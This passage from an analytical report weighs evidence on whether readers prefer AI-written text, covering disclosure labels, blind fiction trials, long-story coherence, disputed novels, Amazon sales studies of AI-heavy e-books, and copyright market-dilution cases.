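Some other experiments did find a penalty for the AI label. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which participants judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. But people are poor judges of what persuades them, and they can think less of an argument because of its author yet still be persuaded by its facts. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

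There may be a similar gap between intention and behaviour. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a review of 121 experiments, which found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. That review compared communicators in general, including live chats, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a label.

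### When no label exists, readers supply their own

Most books for sale carry no statement about AI. Amazon requires authors who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated content to the company, but it did not show buyers this information when *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied how suspicion of AI use appears in reviews.

Dibia collected 1,577 reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight non-fiction categories in early 2026. The main analysis used the 863 reviews with one to three stars. GPT-5.2 scored each from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer suspected that an AI had written the book. It was told to ignore reviews that mentioned AI only because the book was about AI. A score of 5 or more counted as suspicion. Dibia then scored 50 of the reviews by hand, including all those the model had flagged, and agreed with the model on 49.

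Only 38 of the critical reviews, or 4.4%, expressed suspicion. The share was 35% in the Generative AI category, but that was 13 reviews out of 37, all of them about three books. No other category exceeded 6%. In Gardening, which came second, some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist.

Other accusations were certainly wrong. Two reviewers blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" seems to have become a way of calling a book shallow or repetitive. Readers who disliked a book for being shallow were also more likely to blame AI if the book was about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for history, self-help and gardening books.

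This is the reverse of the fiction trials, where readers tended to credit people with the stories they liked. Of the critical reviews that raised suspicions of AI, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of other critical reviews. But we can't tell whether suspicion lowered the rating or disappointment led to the suspicion. Dibia also did not score the five-star reviews for suspicion, so satisfied readers may have suspected AI too and not cared.

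A book's average rating can hide readers' suspicion that AI wrote it. The most frequently accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings and reviews, although nine of its 18 most prominent critical reviews expressed suspicion. Dibia does not claim that AI wrote any particular book. Books that attracted suspicion ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than those that didn't, but that comparison includes only books that had already become bestsellers, so it would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

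### Would a label cancel the machine's lead?

Four trials measured the effects of both the text and the label, which allows a direct comparison.

| Trial | Machine's lead from the text | Cost of an AI label compared with a human one | Machine's position with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, poems (7-point scale) | 1.05 points | 0.81 points | 0.24 points ahead |
| Sears and Weisberg, short stories | 6% | 3% | About 3% ahead |
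| Cavalier and colleagues, replies to patients (5-point scale) | 0.30 points | 0.13 points | 0.17 points ahead |
| Haverals and Martin, style exercises | 5 percentage points above parity | 7 percentage points | 2 percentage points behind |

The last column is a measured result for Haverals and Martin, and an estimate for the others that assumes the two effects add. The text mattered more than the label in three of the four trials, though only slightly for poems. The label cancelled the lead in the style exercises, but that lead was small.

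The average penalty from the 16 experiments gives a rough estimate of how true labels would change other results. A penalty of *d* = 0.24 would reduce a win rate of 57% to 50%. The table applies this penalty to some earlier blind results for creative writing by converting each to *d*, subtracting 0.24, and converting it back to a win rate.

| Blind result | Win rate without labels | Estimated win rate with true labels |
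|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* quiz | 54% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned passages, quality, trained readers | 58% | 51% |
| ChatGPT's poems | 68% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned passages, quality, general readers | 70% | 64% |

Haverals and Martin's results offer a partial check on this method. True labels lowered how often their readers chose GPT-4 from 55.3% to 47.8%, a *d* of about 0.27, which is close to the 0.24 used here. But the penalty could easily be larger for trained readers, whom none of these label experiments studied separately, or when the human label names an author the reader loves. The estimate for poems is probably too high, since Porter and Machery's own label effect would reduce it to about 55%.

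A truthful label would therefore probably cancel a slight preference for machine-written fiction, and might turn it into a slight preference for human writing, but it would probably not cancel larger preferences for machine writing. These estimates apply to how readers rate texts and choose between them. The experiments on payment are too small to show whether they also apply to what people buy.

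Gallegos and colleagues point out that most proposed disclosure rules would label the AI's text and leave the human one unlabelled, whereas some studies label both. Patients in the trial by Cavalier and colleagues were 0.13 points less satisfied with a reply labelled as AI-written than with one labelled as human-written, but only 0.09 points less satisfied than with an unlabelled one. The effect of the AI label might therefore be smaller under such a rule at first, then grow if readers came to assume that unlabelled text was written by a person.

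If readers penalise AI-assisted writing as much as fully generated writing, writers who used a model for only a few paragraphs would have a good reason not to mention it, so readers could not safely assume that an unlabelled book was written without AI.

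## Do results from short texts carry over to whole books?

Nobody yet knows whether readers would prefer a machine-written novel to a human one, because no blind trial seems to have compared complete books. Readers preferred passages by fine-tuned models, but those passages were at most 450 words long and took about two minutes to read. A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours. It also needs a plot, consistent characters, early details that matter later and a pace that keeps people reading.

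We can infer that readers who prefer machine-written passages would also prefer machine-written novels only if we assume that the passages are typical of the book, that the book is coherent, and that readers judge a whole book much as they judge its parts. Researchers have tested the coherence of long machine-written fiction in some detail, but have hardly tested how readers respond to it.

### How length can change a preference

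A small preference for the machine's passages could grow, disappear or reverse over a whole book. Suppose that 57% of readers who finish both a machine's novel and a person's prefer the machine's, which matches general readers' win rate for the quality of prompted passages. Each chapter also carries a small chance of a mistake bad enough to make a reader give up, such as a dead character reappearing. Readers who finish only one book prefer that one, and readers who give up on both split evenly. If $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the shares of readers who finish the machine's and the human book, the machine's win rate is

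$$W = 0.57\,s_m s_h + s_m(1-s_h) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s_m)(1-s_h).$$

If the 40-chapter human book loses 1% of its remaining readers in each chapter, 67% (0.99⁴⁰) finish it. The table shows the machine's win rate for three made-up rates at which readers give up on its book.

| Readers lost per chapter of the machine's book | Win rate, 1 chapter | Win rate, 10 chapters | Win rate, 40 chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
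| 0.5% | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| 1% | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| 2% | 56% | 51% | 41% |

The three machine books are almost impossible to tell apart by their single chapters alone. A trial would need about 50,000 choices per book to reliably distinguish the book in the top row from the one in the bottom row. But over 40 chapters, the same small difference determines which book readers prefer.

The example leaves out other effects of length. Over a whole book, readers may grow fonder of a narrator's voice or tire of its habits. Nobody has measured how often readers actually give up, so the example shows only that a passage trial can't settle the question.

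### The longest texts that readers have judged

The longest machine-written story of known length in the fiction trials had 1,626 words, about a sixtieth of the length of a 100,000-word novel. It was one of GPT-4o's two stories in Farrell's library experiment.

Researchers have used language models to generate whole books, but people have mostly rated excerpts from them. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.1, write 325 books averaging 49,000 words. Ten annotators read sampled passages from some of the books and gave average scores above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency and above 3.3 for engagement and surprise, but they had no human-written books for comparison. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extended the method to several languages, with two annotators for each book reading five randomly chosen passages. Readers can't judge from five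 passages whether a book's ending follows from its beginning.

*WebNovelBench* (2025) ranks 24 models against more than 4,000 popular Chinese web novels, but a language model judges the writing, so the ranking is not direct evidence of what readers prefer.

According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, the publisher Castalia House is planning a novel-length blind test, though no result seems to have appeared. AI Central has itself produced novels with AI and expects AI to do well, so the choice of books and readers will need careful checking.

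### Can a language model keep a long story consistent?

Recent models can write novel-length stories in which contradictions don't become more frequent as the story gets longer, at least when software keeps track of the plot. This is a big improvement over the models in the main passage trial.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to look for contradictions. GPT-5's stories had the fewest, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.52. GPT-4o, whose fine-tuned copies beat the human writers in the trial by Chakrabarty and colleagues, averaged only 1,241 words a story and never reached 3,000. Some of the strongest evidence that readers like machine prose therefore comes from a model that could not write a long story in one go.

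Readers of a short excerpt would miss many of the contradictions that Li and colleagues found. When a story contradicted itself about geography, the two conflicting statements were separated by an average of 31% of the story's length. In a 9,000-word story that is about 2,800 words, so a 450-word passage would rarely contain both.

The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, although *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones.

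Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, generated stories of up to 100,000 words. In their system, a model writes an outline and then one chapter at a time. After each chapter, it updates structured notes on each character's situation and knowledge, past events, and plot threads still to be resolved, such as an unanswered question. It can also search earlier chapters. Wan and Chen compared this system with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a running summary after every chapter.

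In an earlier test, a judge model asked to count contradictions in whole stories reported 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words but only 9.3 in stories five times as long, apparently because it missed many in the longer ones. So Wan and Chen had it check roughly the last 10,000 words of each story against everything before them.

| Contradictions per 10,000 words | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
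|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With structured notes, both models had about the same error rate at 100,000 words as at 20,000. The judge scored writing quality between 9.0 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length.

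The contradiction rates in the two studies aren't comparable because the studies used different judges and instructions. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a story in one go, Wan and Chen's judge found about 8 contradictions per 10,000 words, about 70 times the rate Li and colleagues report for GPT-5. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse. Wan and Chen also found that one change to their instructions nearly tripled the number of reported errors.

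Even at a steady error rate, errors add up over a book, as the constant risk per chapter does in the worked example. At 7 contradictions per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word book would have about 70, though some may be false alarms. To know whether that many would put readers off, we would need the rate for published human novels under the same judge, but Wan and Chen checked only machine-written fiction.

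### Would readers notice?

Readers may miss most contradictions. Li and colleagues tested their software on 200 stories that a model had written to include 1,000 deliberate contradictions. They also paid two professional web novelists $1 a story to look for the contradictions. The novelists found 17% of them, and the software found 55%.

The 17% probably understates what a careful reader would catch, because the novelists finished all 200 stories in two days. If the stories averaged about 5,400 words, like those the same model wrote in the main test, they came to over a million words. Even with the stories divided between them, each novelist would have had to read for about 18 hours a day at a normal speed, so they must have skimmed.

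But many people skim novels too, and few look for mistakes. If readers miss most contradictions, they may be very unlikely to give up because of one, and a machine's book could keep most of its lead. The judges' scores are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they finished the book and liked it. The scores also don't measure boredom, which could easily make more readers give up than contradictions such as a change in a character's eye colour.

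### The case for judging a book by its passages

Chakrabarty and colleagues make a good case for testing excerpts. They show a writer's voice, and novelists build books from passages like these, drafting scenes and revising them repeatedly. People who can get good passages from a model can plan the plot, arrange the scenes and correct the mistakes themselves. Stephen Marche worked in a similar way on *Death of an Author*. In an interview with The Creative Penn (2023), he described having ChatGPT write very specific blocks of text and then putting them into Sudowrite, a program for writers.

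Some evidence also suggests that part of a novel can represent the whole. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Matthew Wilkens used software to compare the openings of human novels with the complete books. An opening of about 4,000 words was much more similar to its own book than novels in the same genre typically were to one another. But this similarity is unsurprising, because an opening shares its characters and setting with the rest of the book. It also doesn't measure whether the plot works, and a machine's novel might change more between its beginning and end than a human's.

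Some readers seem to get through long books written with AI. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes a Guardian feature on the romance novelist Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025. Amazon's subscription service pays her for each page read, so she would earn little from books that readers quickly abandoned. Her account suggests that AI-assisted romance can hold readers' attention, but not that they would choose it over romance written by people in a fair comparison.

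### The case against

Much of what people value in a novel depends on having read the rest of it. Suppose a child hides a key in chapter 3 and finds it again as an old woman in chapter 38. The second scene might move someone who has read the whole book and bore someone who hasn't. Readers who saw only excerpts would probably prefer a showier scene, even if it added nothing to the rest of the book. Excerpts therefore leave out some of a novel's strengths and can make its best scenes look weak.

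Results from short texts may not carry over to whole books, because there are signs that machines and people aren't equally good at connecting the parts of a story. The machine stories in *StoryScope*, for example, had subplots less often than the human ones. A novel of 100,000 words usually needs a subplot, though a story of 5,000 words can easily do without one.

The argument that results from excerpts carry over to whole books seems convincing for books that a person plans and edits, since that person can supply the structure. But as the person contributes more, the book's success becomes weaker evidence about machine writing. The argument is much less convincing for novels that a model writes alone, because the passage trials tested only the wording, not the plot.

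### Novels that publishers accepted and then dropped

Several publishers have recently bought novels and then lost or cancelled them over suspected AI use. The novelists deny the accusations, and the public evidence doesn't settle who wrote the books. If a model wrote much of any of them, professional editors liked long machine-written fiction enough to pay for it.

Jerry Falade's debut crime novel attracted 14 bidders and a two-book deal with Minotaur Books reportedly worth $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July 2026, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI use. Falade says the story, characters and voice are his own, and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages.

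Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had already sold *Wild Horse Country* to publishers around the world when her agent told colleagues there was a "significant question-mark" over it. The agent wrote, in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack, that Mertens had categorically denied using AI and had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Schmidt asked why the detector Pangram had flagged the novel when two others hadn't. Mertens has since repeated her denial in a public statement, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

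The most widely read of these novels is Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian schoolteacher fleeing gangs. It won a prize from the retailer Fnac, judged by 400 booksellers and 400 members (Thomas, *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, 2026). The same day, an anonymous account on X posted that Pangram had rated parts of it as almost entirely AI-written. The Goncourt prize then removed the book from its long list. Orélien denies using AI and says he drafted the novel in 2019 (Entangled Text, *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list*, 2026). His French publisher, Grasset, also rejected the accusation. The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel*, 2026).

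A French blogger also ran 20 of Orélien's texts from 2010 to 2017 through Pangram, which rated 14 as fully human and six as mixed. Thomas treats the contrast with the novel's score as evidence against Orélien. But no chatbot of that period could have helped write those texts, so the six mixed ratings were presumably mistakes. Pangram's score for the novel is therefore weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

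### What the disputed novels can tell us

Unlike the passage trials, these cases let editors and jurors judge a whole book. But even if someone proved that a model had helped write one of these books, we would still need to know how much it contributed. Polishing an author's sentences is a much smaller contribution than inventing the plot.

The judges weren't strictly blind either, because they believed that a person had written the book, and that belief tends to raise readers' ratings. An editor's bid reflects expected sales, the author's life story and rival bids as well as the quality of the writing. The Fnac prize had 800 jurors, but its result concerns a single winning novel, so it has the same weakness as a quiz with thousands of readers but only five pairs of passages.

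We also don't know how many machine-written manuscripts editors turned down. Three sales out of ten such submissions would be impressive, while three out of 10,000 would suggest that editors nearly always reject them. We do have a count of AI-assisted entries for the Hoshi award, a Japanese prize for short fiction that allows AI. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries in 2026 (23%) as partly AI-created, and that three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. If AI use made no difference, the chance of at least three of the four winners having used it would be only about 4%. Even that result is hard to interpret, because one winner apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, while another heavily rewrote material from ChatGPT.

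The publishers' later decisions don't show that they stopped liking the novels. US copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so doubts about authorship could keep a publisher from risking millions on a manuscript it admires as much as before.

Such accidental tests may become less common, because an editor who sees a detector's score before reading a manuscript is no longer judging it blind. Friedman (2026) reports in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that Penguin Random House has said publicly that it uses AI detection software, and she suspects that many other publishers use it without saying so.

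## What do book sales say about readers' preferences?

Among self-published novels on Amazon, those with a lot of machine-written text sell about half as many copies per title as those with none. This gap is weak evidence of whose writing readers prefer, because buyers choose a book before they read it, and the authors who use AI differ from those who don't. It need not contradict the blind trials, in which general readers often liked machine text at least as much as human text.

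### Fourteen thousand self-published novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded books that had hardly sold and randomly sampled the rest, for a final sample of 14,419 e-books. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales figures up to June 2026. The team includes all three researchers behind the trial of fine-tuned passages.

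The researchers ran the full text of every book through the detector Pangram, which divides a text into sections and labels each one. They put a book in the "substantial" group if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its sections, in the "light" group if it flagged fewer, and in the "no AI text" group if it flagged none. None of the books included a statement about whether AI had helped write them. The table covers pre-orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale.

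| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Sales per title (average book = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 1.14 |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.61 |

The last column divides each group's share of sales by its share of titles. Dividing the figure for substantial AI text by the figure for none gives

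$$\frac{12.1/20.0}{71.7/62.9} \approx 0.53,$$

so an AI-heavy book sold 53% as many copies as a book with no AI text. The same sum for revenue gives 49%. Most of the shortfall comes from books that are mostly machine-written. Those with 25% to 50% AI text sold 84% as many copies as the average book, and those with more than 50% sold 53% as many.

These figures combine several years, which could exaggerate the gap. Suppose every book published one year sells 200 copies and every book published the next sells 100, while the AI-heavy share of new books rises from 10% to 40%. If the number of new books stays the same, AI-heavy books average 120 copies over the two years and the others 160, although both kinds sold equally well in each year. Something like this may have happened here, because AI-heavy books became more common while new books in general earned less.

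### How far have AI-heavy books spread?

AI-heavy books grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Books with light AI text accounted for about another 19%. The AI-heavy share of new releases rose in all eight genre groups.

AI-heavy books were a little under half as likely as books with no AI text to be among the best-selling 5%, and they made up 10% of that group over the whole period. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the top 25 sampled books in each genre. By the end of the period, 31% of the newcomers to these rankings were AI-heavy, and the AI-heavy share of top places had risen fastest in crime romance, science fiction and mysteries. The rankings include only sampled books, so they are not Amazon's bestseller lists.

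The top-earning AI-heavy book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission. Eight books under one author name brought in a total of $1.7 million. Partly machine-written novels can therefore sell very well when buyers aren't told about the AI, but these sales don't show that buyers would have liked human-written versions less.

The lead of human-written books over AI-heavy books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more of the books were in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try an unfamiliar author at no extra cost, which might help AI-heavy books. But this comparison uses only some of the eight genre groups, and those groups differ in many other ways.

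The researchers also measured how much of each top-selling book consisted of rare phrases, which they defined as sequences of at least five words that appear in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. These phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books and 38% in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text, compared with an average of 19% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Higher-earning AI-heavy books had more of these phrases, but this doesn't show that the phrases made readers buy them. It also doesn't show that the books copied particular human authors, because other AI-written books could contain the same phrases.

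### Ten million e-books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers non-fiction as well as fiction. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled 331,360 of the roughly ten million e-books released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025, and ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books in the sample. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Pangram detected AI text in 23% of new books in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025.

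The two economists use "quality" to mean whatever makes people buy a book. They measured it by the number of ratings a book had from Amazon customers, adjusted to estimate the number it would have six years after release. For an older set of e-books, the correlation between the number of ratings and estimated sales, both on a logarithmic scale, was about 0.4 after a month and 0.6 after seven months. The measure is therefore a rough guide to popularity and does not directly measure how good the writing is. It is least certain for the newest books, which had only a few months of ratings. If machine-written books lose readers faster than other books, the adjustment would make them look too popular.

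AI books received an estimated 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month, and their star ratings were 0.2 of a star lower. Star ratings are a better measure than sales of what readers think of the text, because most people read at least some of a book before rating it. But different people rated different books, and they had all chosen the books they rated.

To find out why AI books were less popular, Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrow categories, such as women sleuths and world history. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

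| Year of release | Fewer ratings for AI books, all authors | Fewer ratings for AI books, same author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2024 | 84% | 30% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Most of the sales gap comes from which authors use AI, since over half of it disappears when an author's AI books are compared with the same author's other books. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used AI more.

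The gap across all authors narrowed by much more than chance would explain, probably more because better authors took up AI than because the technology improved. The same-author gap fell from 35% to 29%, and the economists suggest that improved technology was the reason. That is plausible, but the fall is well within the margin of error and nearly disappears when they account for how many AI books each author had already published.

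### How much did readers gain?

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. They used a standard model of demand, in which this value is proportional to

$$\ln\left[1+\left(\sum_j e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right].$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the appeal of book *j*, estimated from its ratings, and σ measures how readily readers substitute one book for another. When σ is high, a new book mostly takes readers from similar books and adds little value. The economists calculated the total with all of a year's new books, then without the AI books.

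By this method, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on σ. AI books more than doubled the number of new titles in 2025, so a 7% gain means most of them added very little. The model leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books and assumes that human authors would have written the same books without AI.

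### Have human authors lost out?

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before ChatGPT, because those authors have published more since 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues find that books with no AI text now earn less. Both findings can be true, because the first study counts books and the second measures revenue per book. For example, an author who used to publish two novels a year that earned $5,000 each might now publish three that earn $3,500 each, doing more work for about the same income. Some of the extra books by established authors may also contain AI text. Neither study reports whether human authors' total incomes rose or fell.

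The studies conflict more directly on whether human-written books became less popular. The economists' measure of their popularity stayed roughly level from 2020 to 2025. In the study of genre fiction, average launch revenue for books with no AI text fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of the eight genre groups. Differences in method could explain the conflict. The economists included non-fiction, and they averaged the logarithm of ratings, which describes a typical book. Average revenue depends much more on a few bestsellers, so it could have fallen because the biggest bestsellers earned less.

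Some of the evidence that AI-heavy books took revenue from human-written ones is weaker than it looks. In the genre-fiction sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over three years while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it began with only new books and later consisted mostly of older ones. If one book came out each quarter and earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every quarter after that, revenue per selling book would fall from $100 to $26 over the same 13 quarters without any change in the market.

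Books with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest, and about 63% where AI-heavy books were most common. Some of that fall would happen even if the places were filled at random, because books with no AI text also made up a smaller share of the releases.

The comparison of launch revenue is better, because it gives every book the same time on sale. Less successful authors are also more likely to adopt AI, which should have raised average revenue among those who didn't, yet it fell. But launch revenue rose for every group of books in 2024, when AI was already spreading, and fell only afterwards. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump can't explain the fall, because revenue per human-written book rose 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and spread least. That is one exception among eight, and a rise in fantasy's popularity could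 have caused it. Human authors of genre fiction probably do earn less per book than in 2023, but it isn't clear how much of that is due to AI.

### Why sales are not a blind preference test

In a blind trial, researchers choose which texts readers see, and only the text differs. Sales also depend on advantages that established authors have, such as a mailing list, reviews from earlier books and readers waiting for the next one in a series. A newcomer using AI usually has none of these. The same-author comparison removes much of this difference, but an author may use AI mainly for books they care less about or want to finish quickly.

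Amazon's rankings and recommendations can then magnify an early advantage by making a book that sells well in its first week more visible, so two equally enjoyable books can end up with very different sales. Neither study had data on Amazon's recommendations or on authors' advertising.

However, AI books in the economists' sample cost about $8 on average, and human-written ones about $16.50. Lower prices normally increase sales, so AI books might have sold even less if they had cost as much as the human-written ones.

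A disclosure penalty probably explains little of the gap, because most buyers see no disclosure, though a few reviewers suspect AI anyway.

Detector errors also affect which books count as human. Pangram flagged only one of the 30 passages from fine-tuned models that readers preferred to human ones, so a novel by a similar model would probably count as having no AI text. The sales figures therefore cover machine writing that software can recognise, and may leave out the kind that did best in blind trials. Because the economists checked previews, they would also miss AI text that begins later in a book.

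False alarms are rarer, at 0.04% according to Pangram's developer. If each of a novel's 300 sections independently had that chance of being wrongly flagged, about 11% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged section and fall into the "light" group. False alarms would hardly ever push a human novel over the 25% line.

### How can a book win blind trials and sell badly?

A book's sales depend on how many shoppers look at it and what share of them buy it. Suppose a machine-written novel would win 57% of blind comparisons with a human one, and shoppers who look at both are more likely to buy it in the same proportion, 57 to 43. If only 40% as many shoppers ever look at the machine's book, its sales relative to the human book's are

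$$0.40 \times \frac{57}{43} \approx 0.53,$$

the same ratio as in the genre-fiction study. The 40% is invented, but it is easy to imagine an unknown author reaching less than half of an established author's audience.

The AI books sold on Amazon also differ from the texts in the trials. Admired novelists had already supplied the content for the passages written by fine-tuned models, whereas many of the AI books come from first-time authors who had to think of the plot themselves. A buyer who finds the plot dull won't buy the sequel, even if the prose is smooth.

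Shoppers can also browse until they find a human author they like better than the machine, and then buy everything by that author.

A growing share of sales for books written largely by AI doesn't show that readers have come to prefer machine writing. That share could grow because more of these books are being published, even if each one sells poorly.

### Market dilution and fair use

These findings have become important in US copyright lawsuits by authors against AI companies that trained models on their books without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent. One of the four factors courts weigh is how the copying affects the market for the original work. Market dilution is the theory that a model trained on books harms this market by making it easy to produce huge numbers of competing books, even if none of them copies a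 particular book.

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, took up the dilution theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). He ruled for Meta, but wrote that "in many circumstances" training on protected works without permission will be illegal, according to Manatt's *Making Sense of the First Two*. The authors who sued had presented no real evidence of dilution, and their claim would have survived that stage if they had, as Winters and Mechling (2025) explain. The US Copyright Office had also supported the theory in a pre-publication report on AI training.

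Two days before the Meta decision, another judge in the same district, William Alsup, had rejected the dilution argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared training a model to teaching "schoolchildren to write well", which copyright law doesn't treat as a harm, according to the Mass Law Blog. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more competing books than a schoolchild who learns to write.

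Chhabria wanted to know whether machine-written and human-written books compete in the same market, and how that competition affects sales. Preference trials help with the first question. If readers choose a model's imitation of an author over a skilled person's imitation, some might also accept it in place of the author's own books. The researchers who ran the trial of fine-tuned passages make this argument from their results. But their readers never chose between the imitation and the author's own work, and they didn't buy anything, so the trial can't show that any author lost a sale.

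Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI-heavy books can dilute the market, taking revenue from other authors through numbers alone, whatever the books' quality. On this view, dilution could happen even if readers in blind trials clearly preferred human writing.

### The arguments against dilution

Critics say that copyright protects authors against copying, not against competition. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in which readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*. If those romances don't copy *Bridgerton*, the group says, its author Julia Quinn has no right to keep them off the market. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed its own brief against the theory.

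Supporters answer that the unlawful act is the original copying of books for training, and that competition from the finished model is only the resulting harm. This answers the *Bridgerton* example, but the harm is still hard to connect to a particular book, because a model trained on millions of books would probably write romances about as well without any one of them. The law professor Matthew Sag similarly objects in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that dilution is a speculative collective harm that fits poorly with individual rights. He accepts that indirect substitution for an author's expression might count in some cases.

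The companies also dispute the facts. Microsoft told a court in November 2026 that print sales of 125 of the suing authors' books fell more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in sales, but all the books came out before 2017. A book's sales often fall quickly at first and then level off, so a slower decline doesn't show that AI had no effect. Print editions of established authors' books may also compete less with AI books than self-published romances do.

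### What have the courts decided since?

The largest current test is a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The court has received 56 briefs from outside parties, and at least 44 discuss dilution, according to Kang.

The authors can no longer use the genre-fiction study in their part of the case. Chakrabarty is an expert witness for the authors, and OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that the authors' lawyers had funded the paper. The authors and the researchers denied this under oath. The authors then said they would no longer rely on the paper, and on 6 October 2026 Stein granted an unopposed request to bar them from using it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). He did not decide who had funded the study or whether its findings were sound.

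The first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The court upheld a decision that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using material from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing search tool. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a flood of new novels counts as market harm. In the OpenAI case, both sides finished their written arguments on fair use in November, and the court has not yet scheduled a hearing, according to Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).
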